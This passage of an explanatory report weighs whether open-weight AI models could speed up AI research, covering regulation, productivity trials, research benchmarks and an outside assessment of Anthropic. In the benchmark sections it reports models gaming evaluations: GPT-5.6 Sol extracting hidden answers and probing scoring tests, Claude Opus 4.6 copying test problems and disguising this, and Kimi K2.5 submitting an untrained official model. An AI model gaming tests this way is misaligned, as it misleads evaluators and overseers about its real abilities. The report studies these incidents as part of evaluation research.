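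These thresholds apply to what a company does internally, and none of IFP's 23 recommendations is about open release. Several concern who can get the technology. IFP wants the government to agree security guidelines against the theft of weights, close gaps in the controls on AI chips, and help companies stop rivals from training models on the outputs of American ones. Congress and federal agencies could enforce much of this. Letting a company publish a model with the same abilities would seem inconsistent with these measures, but IFP also lists the concentration of power in one company as a danger of automated research, and open release is one remedy for that.

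The Institute for Security and Technology, another US think tank, is still working out where the thresholds should be. It began its project with an $875,000 grant, and said in its announcement that there were no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. The project is entirely about AI research ability, but the safeguards are for systems that can improve themselves, wherever they run. The institute cannot enforce a threshold, but according to its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, it is working with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies, who could adopt one.

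Export controls are the only tool discussed here that a government has already used on particular models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide. Anthropic could do this because it hosted the models. A developer cannot switch a model off once it has published the weights, and Khawam argues that export controls then work only at the right chokepoints.

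A government that wanted to apply an AI-research threshold through export law would have to act before the weights were published, or control something a downloader still needs, such as chips. It could do little about a model that a foreign company had already published.

The proposals largely address either open release or AI research ability, but not both, most likely because they began from different problems. Those on open release started from misuse by outsiders, while those on research ability started from what happens inside a few companies.

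### The legal position

In the United States, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable federal rules specifically for open-weight models in July 2025. The order to Anthropic shows that the government can still use export law to restrict a particular model. According to METR, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and comply with a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law largely lets developers decide what those thresholds are, but a company whose framework said it would not publish models above a certain level of AI research ability would be legally required to follow that rule.

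The EU's AI Act allows open-weight release. It exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers of those models must evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. Under the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, a developer also defines measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. A developer could base a tier on AI research ability. The rules also apply after release. Tse and colleagues explain that a person whose modifications significantly change a model's capabilities or systemic risk becomes its provider, with a provider's duties. Someone in Europe who built a much stronger version of an open model could therefore be responsible for the result.

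China's 2023 measures on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, and according to Özcan and colleagues they deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has issued more relevant guidance, calling on developers and open-source communities to agree shared rules, warn users of the risks and state which uses they prohibit. As Tse and colleagues describe it, the guidance is advice on releasing models responsibly and sets no level of ability at which a developer must stop.

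OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that safety policies such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's might have to become widely mandated standards, with auditors, governments or international bodies involved (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*). Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that the company wants talks on international standards to cover both open and closed models.

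Enforcing an AI-research threshold requires knowing whether a model has crossed it. Sarma and colleagues found that leading laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research AI does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. Without the last figure, outsiders can't tell whether faster progress is "attributable to AI".

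## Randomized trials of AI help for software and research work

Any threshold based on research speed-up requires measuring the speed-up. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can give badly wrong answers. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company where the first developers to adopt AI tools had produced far more than their colleagues even before they adopted them, so a simple comparison would have wrongly attributed that difference to AI.

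Researchers can avoid this by choosing at random who gets the AI. If enough people take part, the group with AI and the group without it will be about equally skilled and motivated, and alike in ways nobody thought to measure. A large difference in their results is then probably due to the AI.

Researchers can randomise people, tasks or teams. Randomising people is simplest, but some developers produce many times as much as others, so it can take hundreds or thousands of participants to detect a modest effect. Randomising tasks requires far fewer people, because each developer does some tasks with AI and some without and can be compared with themselves. But this measures only task speed, and only on the tasks that developers enter. Randomising whole teams makes sense when one person's use of AI affects the others, for instance because they have to review the code it writes. This needs more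 participants, because teammates tend to resemble each other and a team of six therefore provides less evidence than six unconnected people.

Premise 1 is about research uplift. Trials that count everything people produce over several months come closer to measuring it than trials that time single tasks.

### METR's 2025 trial

In early 2025, METR tested the best AI tools then available with 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

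Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. They estimated how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for that job. Together, the developers completed 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

Defining the task before random assignment matters because AI tends to write longer code, and people using it may split their work into smaller tasks. Counting lines of code or completed tasks could then show a gain even if nobody had done more work.

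On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the jobs took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts for predictions. The 34 economists predicted time savings of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

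The developers' forecasts of how long jobs would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6, where 1 is the maximum. But the developers misjudged how AI affected those times. Some reported that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster, but the trial could not settle this. Their error is a good reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up, such as those of Anthropic's staff.

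Screen recordings show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, and presumably used it where it didn't help.
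- They knew the code so well that AI had little to add.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable.
- It lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors share.

The sample was too small to confirm any of them.

The trial was also too small to give a precise estimate of the slowdown. The confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true effect, ran from 2% to 39% longer. The trial is strong evidence against the 24% time saving the developers expected, but weaker evidence that AI slowed them down much.

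Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from their result, which they say is consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The developers in this trial may resemble researchers at a leading laboratory working on training code they have known for years, but they probably don't resemble someone who downloads a model and starts a new project with it.

### The 2026 follow-up

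METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. By then many developers used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. For the ten returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, they took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. The returning developers' interval also slightly overlaps the one from the first trial, so the apparent reversal is uncertain.

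METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that would have barred AI on half of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the developers METR surveyed said they chose not to submit some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

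A trial can miss a large saving if developers keep some tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each, with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the trial will show no saving, and recruiting more developers who do the same would not change that result.

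Some developers dropped tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Others ran several agents at once and had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, though refusals and missing tasks involved only a minority of developers and tasks. The estimates could also overstate the benefit, because some developers said they chose different tasks when they had agents, and the time they saved may have been on work that mattered less.

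METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this method of running trials "now unreliable" but says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. Since both intervals include zero, that judgement must rest largely on what developers told METR. In the first trial, developers' own impressions were wrong. Developers' refusal to work without AI shows that they value it, but it is weaker evidence that AI makes them faster. Still, the tools had improved a great deal between the two trials, and it would be surprising if developers had not benefited at all.

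### Earlier trials

The first trials of AI coding tools found larger gains. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write a simple web server, and paid them more the faster they finished. Half got GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed. Among the roughly three-quarters of participants who finished, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 56% (confidence interval 21% to 89%). Participants guessed that Copilot raised productivity by 35%, well below the measured gain, so people can also underestimate how much AI helps them.

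In 2024, Google gave 96 of its engineers a harder task, which was to add a message-logging service to ten files of code they had not seen before (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, *How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). The engineers took 96 minutes on average with Google's AI features and 114 without them. After adjusting for seniority and other differences between the engineers, Paradis and colleagues estimated that the AI features reduced the time by 21%, but the interval around that estimate runs from 40% less time to 3% more.

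*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials of Copilot from 2022 and 2023, which followed 4,867 developers in their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Accenture randomised individuals, the manufacturer randomised teams, and Microsoft did some of each. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. A pull request is a bundle of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review and add to the project. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the plausible range is about 6% to 46%. Results varied between trials, according to the published version.

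People offered the AI in these trials often didn't use it, the reverse of the problem in METR's later trial. Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers who were offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Cui and colleagues therefore had to work out the effect on users from the difference between the groups. For example, if 40% of a group use a tool and the whole group's output rises by 10%, the users' output must have risen by about 25%, assuming the tool didn't affect the others' output. Microsoft ended its trial early because developers in the group without Copilot had begun asking for it.

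| Trial | Units randomised | Work | Measured effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | One simple web server | 56% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | Individuals and teams at three companies | Ordinary work | 26% more pull requests |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | One task in unfamiliar code | 21% less time; interval includes no effect |
| Becker and colleagues | 246 tasks by 16 developers | Real jobs in familiar projects | 19% more time |
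| METR, second trial | Over 800 tasks by 57 developers | Real jobs in open-source projects | 18% less time (returning developers), 4% less (new ones); both intervals include no effect |

The tools improved between 2022 and early 2025, yet the measured gains shrank. Differences in the people and the tasks are the likeliest reason.

Less experienced people probably gain more because a model can supply knowledge they lack, while an expert already has that knowledge and still has to check the model's work. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers. Peng and colleagues did too, though their finding is based on 70 people and just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. At Google, senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more than junior ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

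Simple tasks suit AI because the instructions contain nearly all the information needed, and automatic tests show when the work is finished. Becker and colleagues point out that the web server in the 2022 trial also resembles many programs in the models' training data. In a large project, new code has to fit unwritten conventions and satisfy reviewers.

This matters for open release because the people who download a model will often be less skilled than the staff of a leading laboratory. They could gain more in percentage terms and still produce much less, because their starting output is lower. AI research is also very different from writing a web server to a fixed specification.

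### A larger trial in 2026

The design registered for a trial held in August 2026 avoids some of METR's difficulties. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) randomised 6,806 employees of an IT services company in India and expected about 5,000 to attend. Some got no AI, some got GitHub Copilot with Claude Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, and some got Copilot with stronger Claude models as well. Each person had seven hours for 14 programming tasks, and hidden tests scored their work. The registration gives no results.

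The company removed everyone's existing AI tools before the trial. Employees learned which group they were in only when they logged in, so those assigned to work without AI could not stay away for that reason. They also had no say in which tasks the trial included.

For half of the tasks, participants had to work out what to build from an interview with a non-programmer. Bennett and colleagues expect AI to help less with these tasks, and comparing them with the other half may show how well AI performs when the goal is unclear, as it often is in research. They also had the same models attempt every task alone. If a model alone scores as well as a person using it, the person adds little, and any benefit from AI depends less on the user's skill.

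But the participants are IT staff, some of whom don't normally write code. All the trials in the table also recruited software developers, and none asked them to make a better AI model. Researchers have also run randomized trials of AI help in biology, including with novices in a laboratory, but that evidence is relevant to biological misuse.

### More code than products

Even a reliable speed-up in programming may produce much less than people expect, because code is only one part of a finished product. Two 2026 studies show this on a larger scale than the trials, though neither assigned AI at random.

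The company that He and colleagues studied set out in June 2025 to double pull requests per engineer within a year, and it put no limit on spending on AI tools. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, and the average rose from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44. They compared each developer's output before and after taking up AI with that of colleagues whose use had not changed, and they estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. Two other statistical methods give about 1.14 and 1.18, and neither result is statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods miss gains that build up as people use AI more.

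The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting up their work, since pull requests got larger. The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so there were about twice as many per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while software did more of the checking. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed about the same, which is reassuring about obvious faults, though problems that develop more slowly might not show up in that figure. He and colleagues did not measure the value of the extra code.

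Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work through to finished software. Using data on more than 100,000 people, they matched developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with similar developers from a year earlier. Using every kind of AI coding tool was associated with 180% more commits, which are saved sets of code changes, but only 50% more projects and 30% more releases of finished software. More new apps also appeared in app stores, but total use of new apps did not increase.

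The contrast between 180% and 30% is a little unfair. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer and colleagues did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because such agents cannot release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, so the fairer comparison is between 140% and 30%, which is still a large gap.

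Demirer and colleagues use this pattern to estimate how easily AI's output can replace human effort at the next stage. They put this elasticity of substitution at 0.25. The elasticity is 0 when a product needs its inputs in fixed proportions, as in Amdahl's law, and 1 in the Cobb-Douglas formula that Kwa applied to Anthropic's code. If AI research worked the same way, Amdahl's law would describe it better than the Cobb-Douglas formula, and Kwa's calculation would overstate the uplift.

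This may not hold for AI research. Demirer and colleagues could see only public code, and developers chose when to use AI. People may also need time to find new apps. An AI laboratory can benefit from a better training method without first attracting users, and its main bottleneck may be chips for experiments rather than reviewers. Still, both studies show that counting code is a poor way to decide whether a model has crossed an AI-research threshold.

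### Testing the effect of an open release

None of these trials tested whether an open-weight model would help outsiders build a stronger model. A trial could test this by giving some small teams, but not others, a research agent built on the open-weight model.

Organisers might recruit teams of three programmers with some machine learning experience. Every team would get the same starting model, data and research compute, and randomly chosen teams would also get the agent. After eight weeks, each team would hand in its best model.

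Teams without the agent should keep the AI tools that anyone can already get. This would make refusals less likely and measure what the release adds, which is the subject of premise 3. Organisers could measure the total uplift by adding a smaller group with no AI. They could also have the agent work alone with the same compute, as Bennett and colleagues did, to find out how much the people contribute.

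Running the agent also takes chips. If the organisers supplied these separately, teams with the agent would have more compute as well as more help. The compute used to run the agent should therefore come out of each team's fixed budget, as it would for someone who downloaded the model.

The outcome would be the finished model's score on tests in several fields, kept hidden so that teams could not train towards the answers. Scores alone would not show the uplift, because nobody knows how much research five extra points represent. Organisers could therefore give some of the teams without the agent more time. If those teams needed 16 weeks to match what teams with the agent achieved in eight, the uplift would be about 2. Giving extra compute to other teams without the agent would show how much they needed to match the agent's help.

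The main difficulty is the number of teams needed. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting an effect half as large as the standard deviation (the typical spread) of teams' scores takes about 64 teams in each group, while an effect as large as the standard deviation takes about 16. If each team used $20,000 of compute, the compute for 128 teams would cost about $2.6 million, before paying anyone or including the teams with extra time or compute. A university would struggle to afford this, but it would be a small expense for a leading AI company.

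Teams could also raise their scores without doing any research. The agent is itself a model, probably a better one than the teams start with, so a team could hand in the agent or train its own model to imitate the agent's answers. Organisers could forbid this, but people who download released weights would be free to do it. Organisers could instead let some teams modify the agent and score them on how much they improved it. That is closer to the danger in premise 4, but improving a strong model takes more compute than improving a weak one.

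Teams might also cheat. Becker and colleagues found three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 screen recordings, and the temptation would be greater over eight weeks. Running everything on the organisers' machines would help prevent this and also stop anyone from taking a dangerous model with them.

The trial would have to take place before the developer published the weights, so it might understate how much the agent would help after release. He and colleagues found that the gain from AI kept growing for at least nine months after a software developer first used it, and outsiders would keep improving the released agent. The trial could also overstate the agent's help to someone trying to match the frontier, because methods that improve a small model sometimes fail on a large one.

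## Tests of how well models do AI research on their own

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so most evidence about research ability comes from benchmarks, in which an AI agent works alone on a set task, such as making training code run faster or raising a small model's test scores. The organisers limit the agent's time and computing power, score its result with a program, and compare it with a human result on the same task. They can repeat these tests cheaply on every new model. But the tests do not measure research uplift, because a model that does badly alone may still greatly help a researcher who directs it.

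*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a task close to what someone with few chips might attempt after downloading a model's weights. An agent gets a small base model (one that has had no post-training), a single H100 chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on one of seven tests. The tests cover maths, science, programming, creative writing, health advice and calling other software. The agent can search the web and choose its own data and methods, but it gets no starter code. A full evaluation runs each of four base models on all seven tests, for a total of 28 runs, each costing at most about $30 in chip time.

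That budget covers only the chip for training the small model. The agent runs on separate hardware, and if the agent is a large open-weight model, running it may take dozens of chips.

### One run from start to score

In one run that Rank and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to improve Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on a set of short programming problems called HumanEval. The agent tested the base model on 20 problems, and the model solved none. The agent then searched the web for training data and wrote a training script that filtered out examples matching the test problems.

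The agent first planned to train on about 203,000 examples, twice over, but the run timed out after nearly six hours, when it was only 38% complete. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the training finished. The new model then failed to load because a configuration file was missing, so the agent downloaded it. The model then solved 28.7% of 150 problems. A last round of training on 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%, and the agent submitted the result. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in Claude usage fees. The agent's engineering was competent, and it recovered sensibly from a bad estimate, but it used no new ideas about how to train models.

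The benchmark's overall score is a weighted average of the seven tests. A test counts for more if the companies' own post-training raised scores on it by less, so a point on competition maths is worth about three times as much as a point on calling software. The base models average 7.5, and the official post-trained versions of the same models, used as the standard for comparison, average 51.1.

Comparisons with official post-training are hard to interpret because official post-training takes thousands of chip-hours but aims to make a model good at many things, whereas the agent prepares it for a single test. One agent trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Rank and colleagues caution that this does not mean agents could produce a versatile assistant.

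Early gains on the benchmark are also easier than they look, because base models often give correct answers in the wrong format. Showing them a few worked examples, without any training, raises the average score from 7.5 to 18.1. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily by teaching format and instruction-following, but thought that getting near 50 would probably take harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or training on a stronger model's answers. The best agent scored 23.2 in March 2026, and by November the best general-purpose agent scored 36.2.

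### Older benchmarks and training code

Three benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. MLE-bench consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a site where data scientists compete to build the most accurate model. Rank and colleagues note that later agents reached medal standard in up to 47% of these contests. RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems under time limits. METR has since added it to the larger set of tasks it uses to measure time horizons.

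In PaperBench, agents try to replicate published AI papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that leading models now reproduce published research far better than they could two years ago.

Agents have also improved quickly at speeding up training code. In a 2025 benchmark based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model like GPT-2 as fast as possible, the best agents achieved only 46% of the speed-up that people had found, even with hints. In 2026 the company Prime Intellect reported that agents had beaten its human baseline on the same kind of task.

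Anthropic has its own test of how much a model can speed up a training program by rewriting it. The speed-up was about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. These figures compare the running time of one program before and after the rewrite, so they don't show that research as a whole became 52 times faster. They also depend on how slow the program was to begin with. Engineers at a leading laboratory have already removed most of the obvious waste from their main training code, so the same model would probably speed it up much less.

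Even a real 52-fold speedup in training would speed up a whole project by less, because the rest of the work would take as long as before (Amdahl's law). If training runs take up 40% of the project's time, making them 3 times faster speeds up the project by a factor of about 1.4, and making them 52 times faster raises this only to about 1.6. These figures leave out any extra experiments that faster runs would allow.

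### Time horizons and the effect of cheating

METR's time horizons are the most widely quoted measure of how much AI agents can do alone. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

The method works poorly once a model can do most of the tasks. If the longest tasks take a person about a day, the results provide little evidence of whether a model could do work that takes a person a week, and the estimate depends heavily on a few long tasks.

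In June 2026, METR (2026) got three very different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
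|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, probably gives too low a figure, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success gives too high a figure, since the model might not have been able to. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. If a release policy set its threshold at 40 hours, a normal working week, whether this model exceeded it would depend on the scoring rule.

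METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this judgement, which may well be right, on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, rather than on the time-horizon test. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

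Agents have also cheated on PostTrainBench. Rank and colleagues use a language model to check each run, and a run that breaks the rules gets the untrained model's score. In a later round of tests, the checker flagged 23 cases across five agents. Twelve of them came from 84 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer at the time. For example, it copied test problems into its training data and renamed functions, which made the copying harder to spot. In one run, Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted the official version of the model instead. The checker can make mistakes, so some scores may still include undetected cheating.

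### Research questions without an automatic score

AI work can score well on automatic tests and still be poor. In a study summarised in METR's *Notes*, people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. Research is even harder to score automatically, because much of it is deciding what would count as an answer.

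Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, so that the agents could not look up the findings. One paper was about how far the personas of language models can be controlled. The other was about detecting when data in tables has changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer be reliable. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model usage, rented chips and full web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

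The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty chip setups and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only for logistics such as fixing a bug in the agent software. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed co-authors beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents then tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and drew sweeping conclusions. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent abandoned all six of its approaches within 14 hours and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that the problem had no solution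 of the kind it had been looking for.

Both agents had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Agents on PostTrainBench also rarely change their approach. Rank and colleagues found that nearly all of them relied on supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers) and then adjusted the details.

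A rerun of the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced similar failures, although this agent did find a realistic dataset. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days and could do nothing for the almost 100 hours that remained.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the work and had their own views on how to answer the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Still, the papers were poor enough that other graders would probably have rejected them too, and both exceeded the conference's page limit.

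A bigger uncertainty is how much progress in AI depends on open-ended questions like these. If most of it comes from small improvements to things that are easy to measure, agents with poor judgement could still speed it up a great deal. Under Premise 1, a person can also supply the judgement, so such an agent could be very useful to a capable researcher who has no team of engineers.

### Scores of open-weight models

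Kirgis and colleagues tested only closed models, but PostTrainBench also has results for open-weight models. The March figures below come from Rank and colleagues. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper on a new research agent, reprints the November figures from the benchmark's public results.

| Date of publication | Model | Weights | Agent software | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | Claude Code | 23.2 |
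| March 2026 | GLM-5 | Open | OpenCode | 13.9 |
| March 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Open | OpenCode | 10.3 |
| November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Codex | 36.2 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | Claude Code | 32.9 |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3 | Open | Claude Code | 32.0 |
| November 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Open | Claude Code | 31.7 |

The gap between the best closed and the best open model in the table fell from about nine points to about four. Scores often vary by two points or more when the same agent repeats the benchmark, so Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are effectively tied. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reported earlier results in which GLM-5.2 scored 34.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.1.

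GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Kimi K3 comes entirely from the test of calling software, where models trained by GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and those trained by Kimi K3 averaged 10%. If that test were dropped and the other tests kept their relative weights, Kimi K3 would lead by about two points. Kimi K3 may have scored so low on the software test because training failed or because the checker flagged some of the runs.

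Part of the open models' improvement may come from better agent software. In March they ran on OpenCode, a free tool on which one OpenAI model scored 7.7, compared with 19.7 on OpenAI's own Codex. The newer open models ran on Anthropic's Claude Code. People who download a model can choose their agent software, so the later figures better indicate what they could do with it.

The closed models' scores may also understate how capable their developers' internal models are. Kirgis and colleagues say that Anthropic deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research, and that model scored only 30.7 in the earlier results. Open-weight models can therefore match the closed models on sale without matching the ones laboratories use internally.

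There is much less evidence about DeepSeek and Qwen. Neither set of results in the table includes a DeepSeek agent. The only Qwen agent is Qwen3 Max, which Alibaba offered as a hosted service. It scored 7.4 in March, no better than if it had left the models untrained.

### Improvements after release

Outsiders have already raised the scores of open-weight models well above their levels at release. GLM-4.7 scored 7.5 in March, the same as an untrained model. ANDES, which introduces a tool that helps an agent create training data, later reported a score of 33.4 with the same model.

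*TrainExplorer* gives GLM-5.2 a library of findings from more than 300 papers and makes it change only one part of the training process at a time, to show which changes help. This raised its score from 31.7 to 39.0, above GPT-5.6 Sol's. The system submits whichever model scored highest on the test during the run, which tends to inflate its score. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) compares an agent with and without recorded experience, such as training recipes and known pitfalls. On three tests, the agent closed 75% of the gap to the official models with this experience and 49% without it.

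Those methods do not change the agent's weights, so developers could also use them with many hosted models. In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) did change the weights, by fine-tuning GLM-5.3 on records of 350 experiments in which agents had successfully trained other models, leaving out the decisions they judged to be poor. Its score rose from 36.6 to 48.2, a gain of nearly a third. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because the researchers used a newer version of the benchmark and gave the agent only one small model to train. Still, the gain means that a developer who measured GLM-5.3 just before releasing its weights would have underestimated how well others could soon make it perform.

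The developers reported all these gains themselves, and all the gains came from training models of at most 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the agents. None of the agents produced a model better than itself, which a self-improving loop would require.

A release threshold would require independent test results for the newest models before their weights are released. The tests would need to use the best available agent software and follow an attempt to fine-tune the models for research. Zheng and colleagues' figures for GLM-5.3 are independent of its developer, but they came after its release. Cost should not prevent earlier testing, since Rank and colleagues put the chips for all 28 runs at no more than about $840, plus the fees for running the agent. Fine-tuning a large model first would cost more, and outside testers would need the developer to give them the weights early.

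## How much AI speeds up research inside a leading developer

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best evidence so far for premise 1, that a model can substantially speed up AI research, though outsiders can check only part of it. The assessment used data from inside the company, which is needed to show whether AI helps a leading laboratory improve its models faster. Benchmarks and the randomized trials don't show this, because benchmarks test what an agent can do alone on a small task and the trials covered ordinary programming.

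### METR's access

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, they saw data on pre-training (the first, long training run) and on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. They also saw benchmark results for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. The blogger thezvi, who quotes the assessment at length, lists other material, including staff surveys, counts of code, records of which employees had contributed to which advances, and spending on AI agents over time. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which covered a range of topics but not the most sensitive ones.

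Anthropic turned down a few requests for data. Two of its researchers, whom METR considered the best informed in the company on measuring acceleration, met METR often, collected data and did some of the analysis. Their help probably made the work possible in 11 weeks, but it also meant that METR got much of its information through employees of the company it was assessing. METR called its "pipeline of information" relatively narrow, as The Indian Express reports. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

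METR received access on the condition that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's overall conclusions depended on the removed material, but METR remained free to publish them and to disclose that dependence.

### The rate of improvement

METR's main figure comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's models gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The models therefore gained about as many points in the last year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

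Thomas notes that the estimate varied more widely under other methods METR examined. METR is also less certain than the interval suggests. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the METR staff on the project hold this view, but some disagree.

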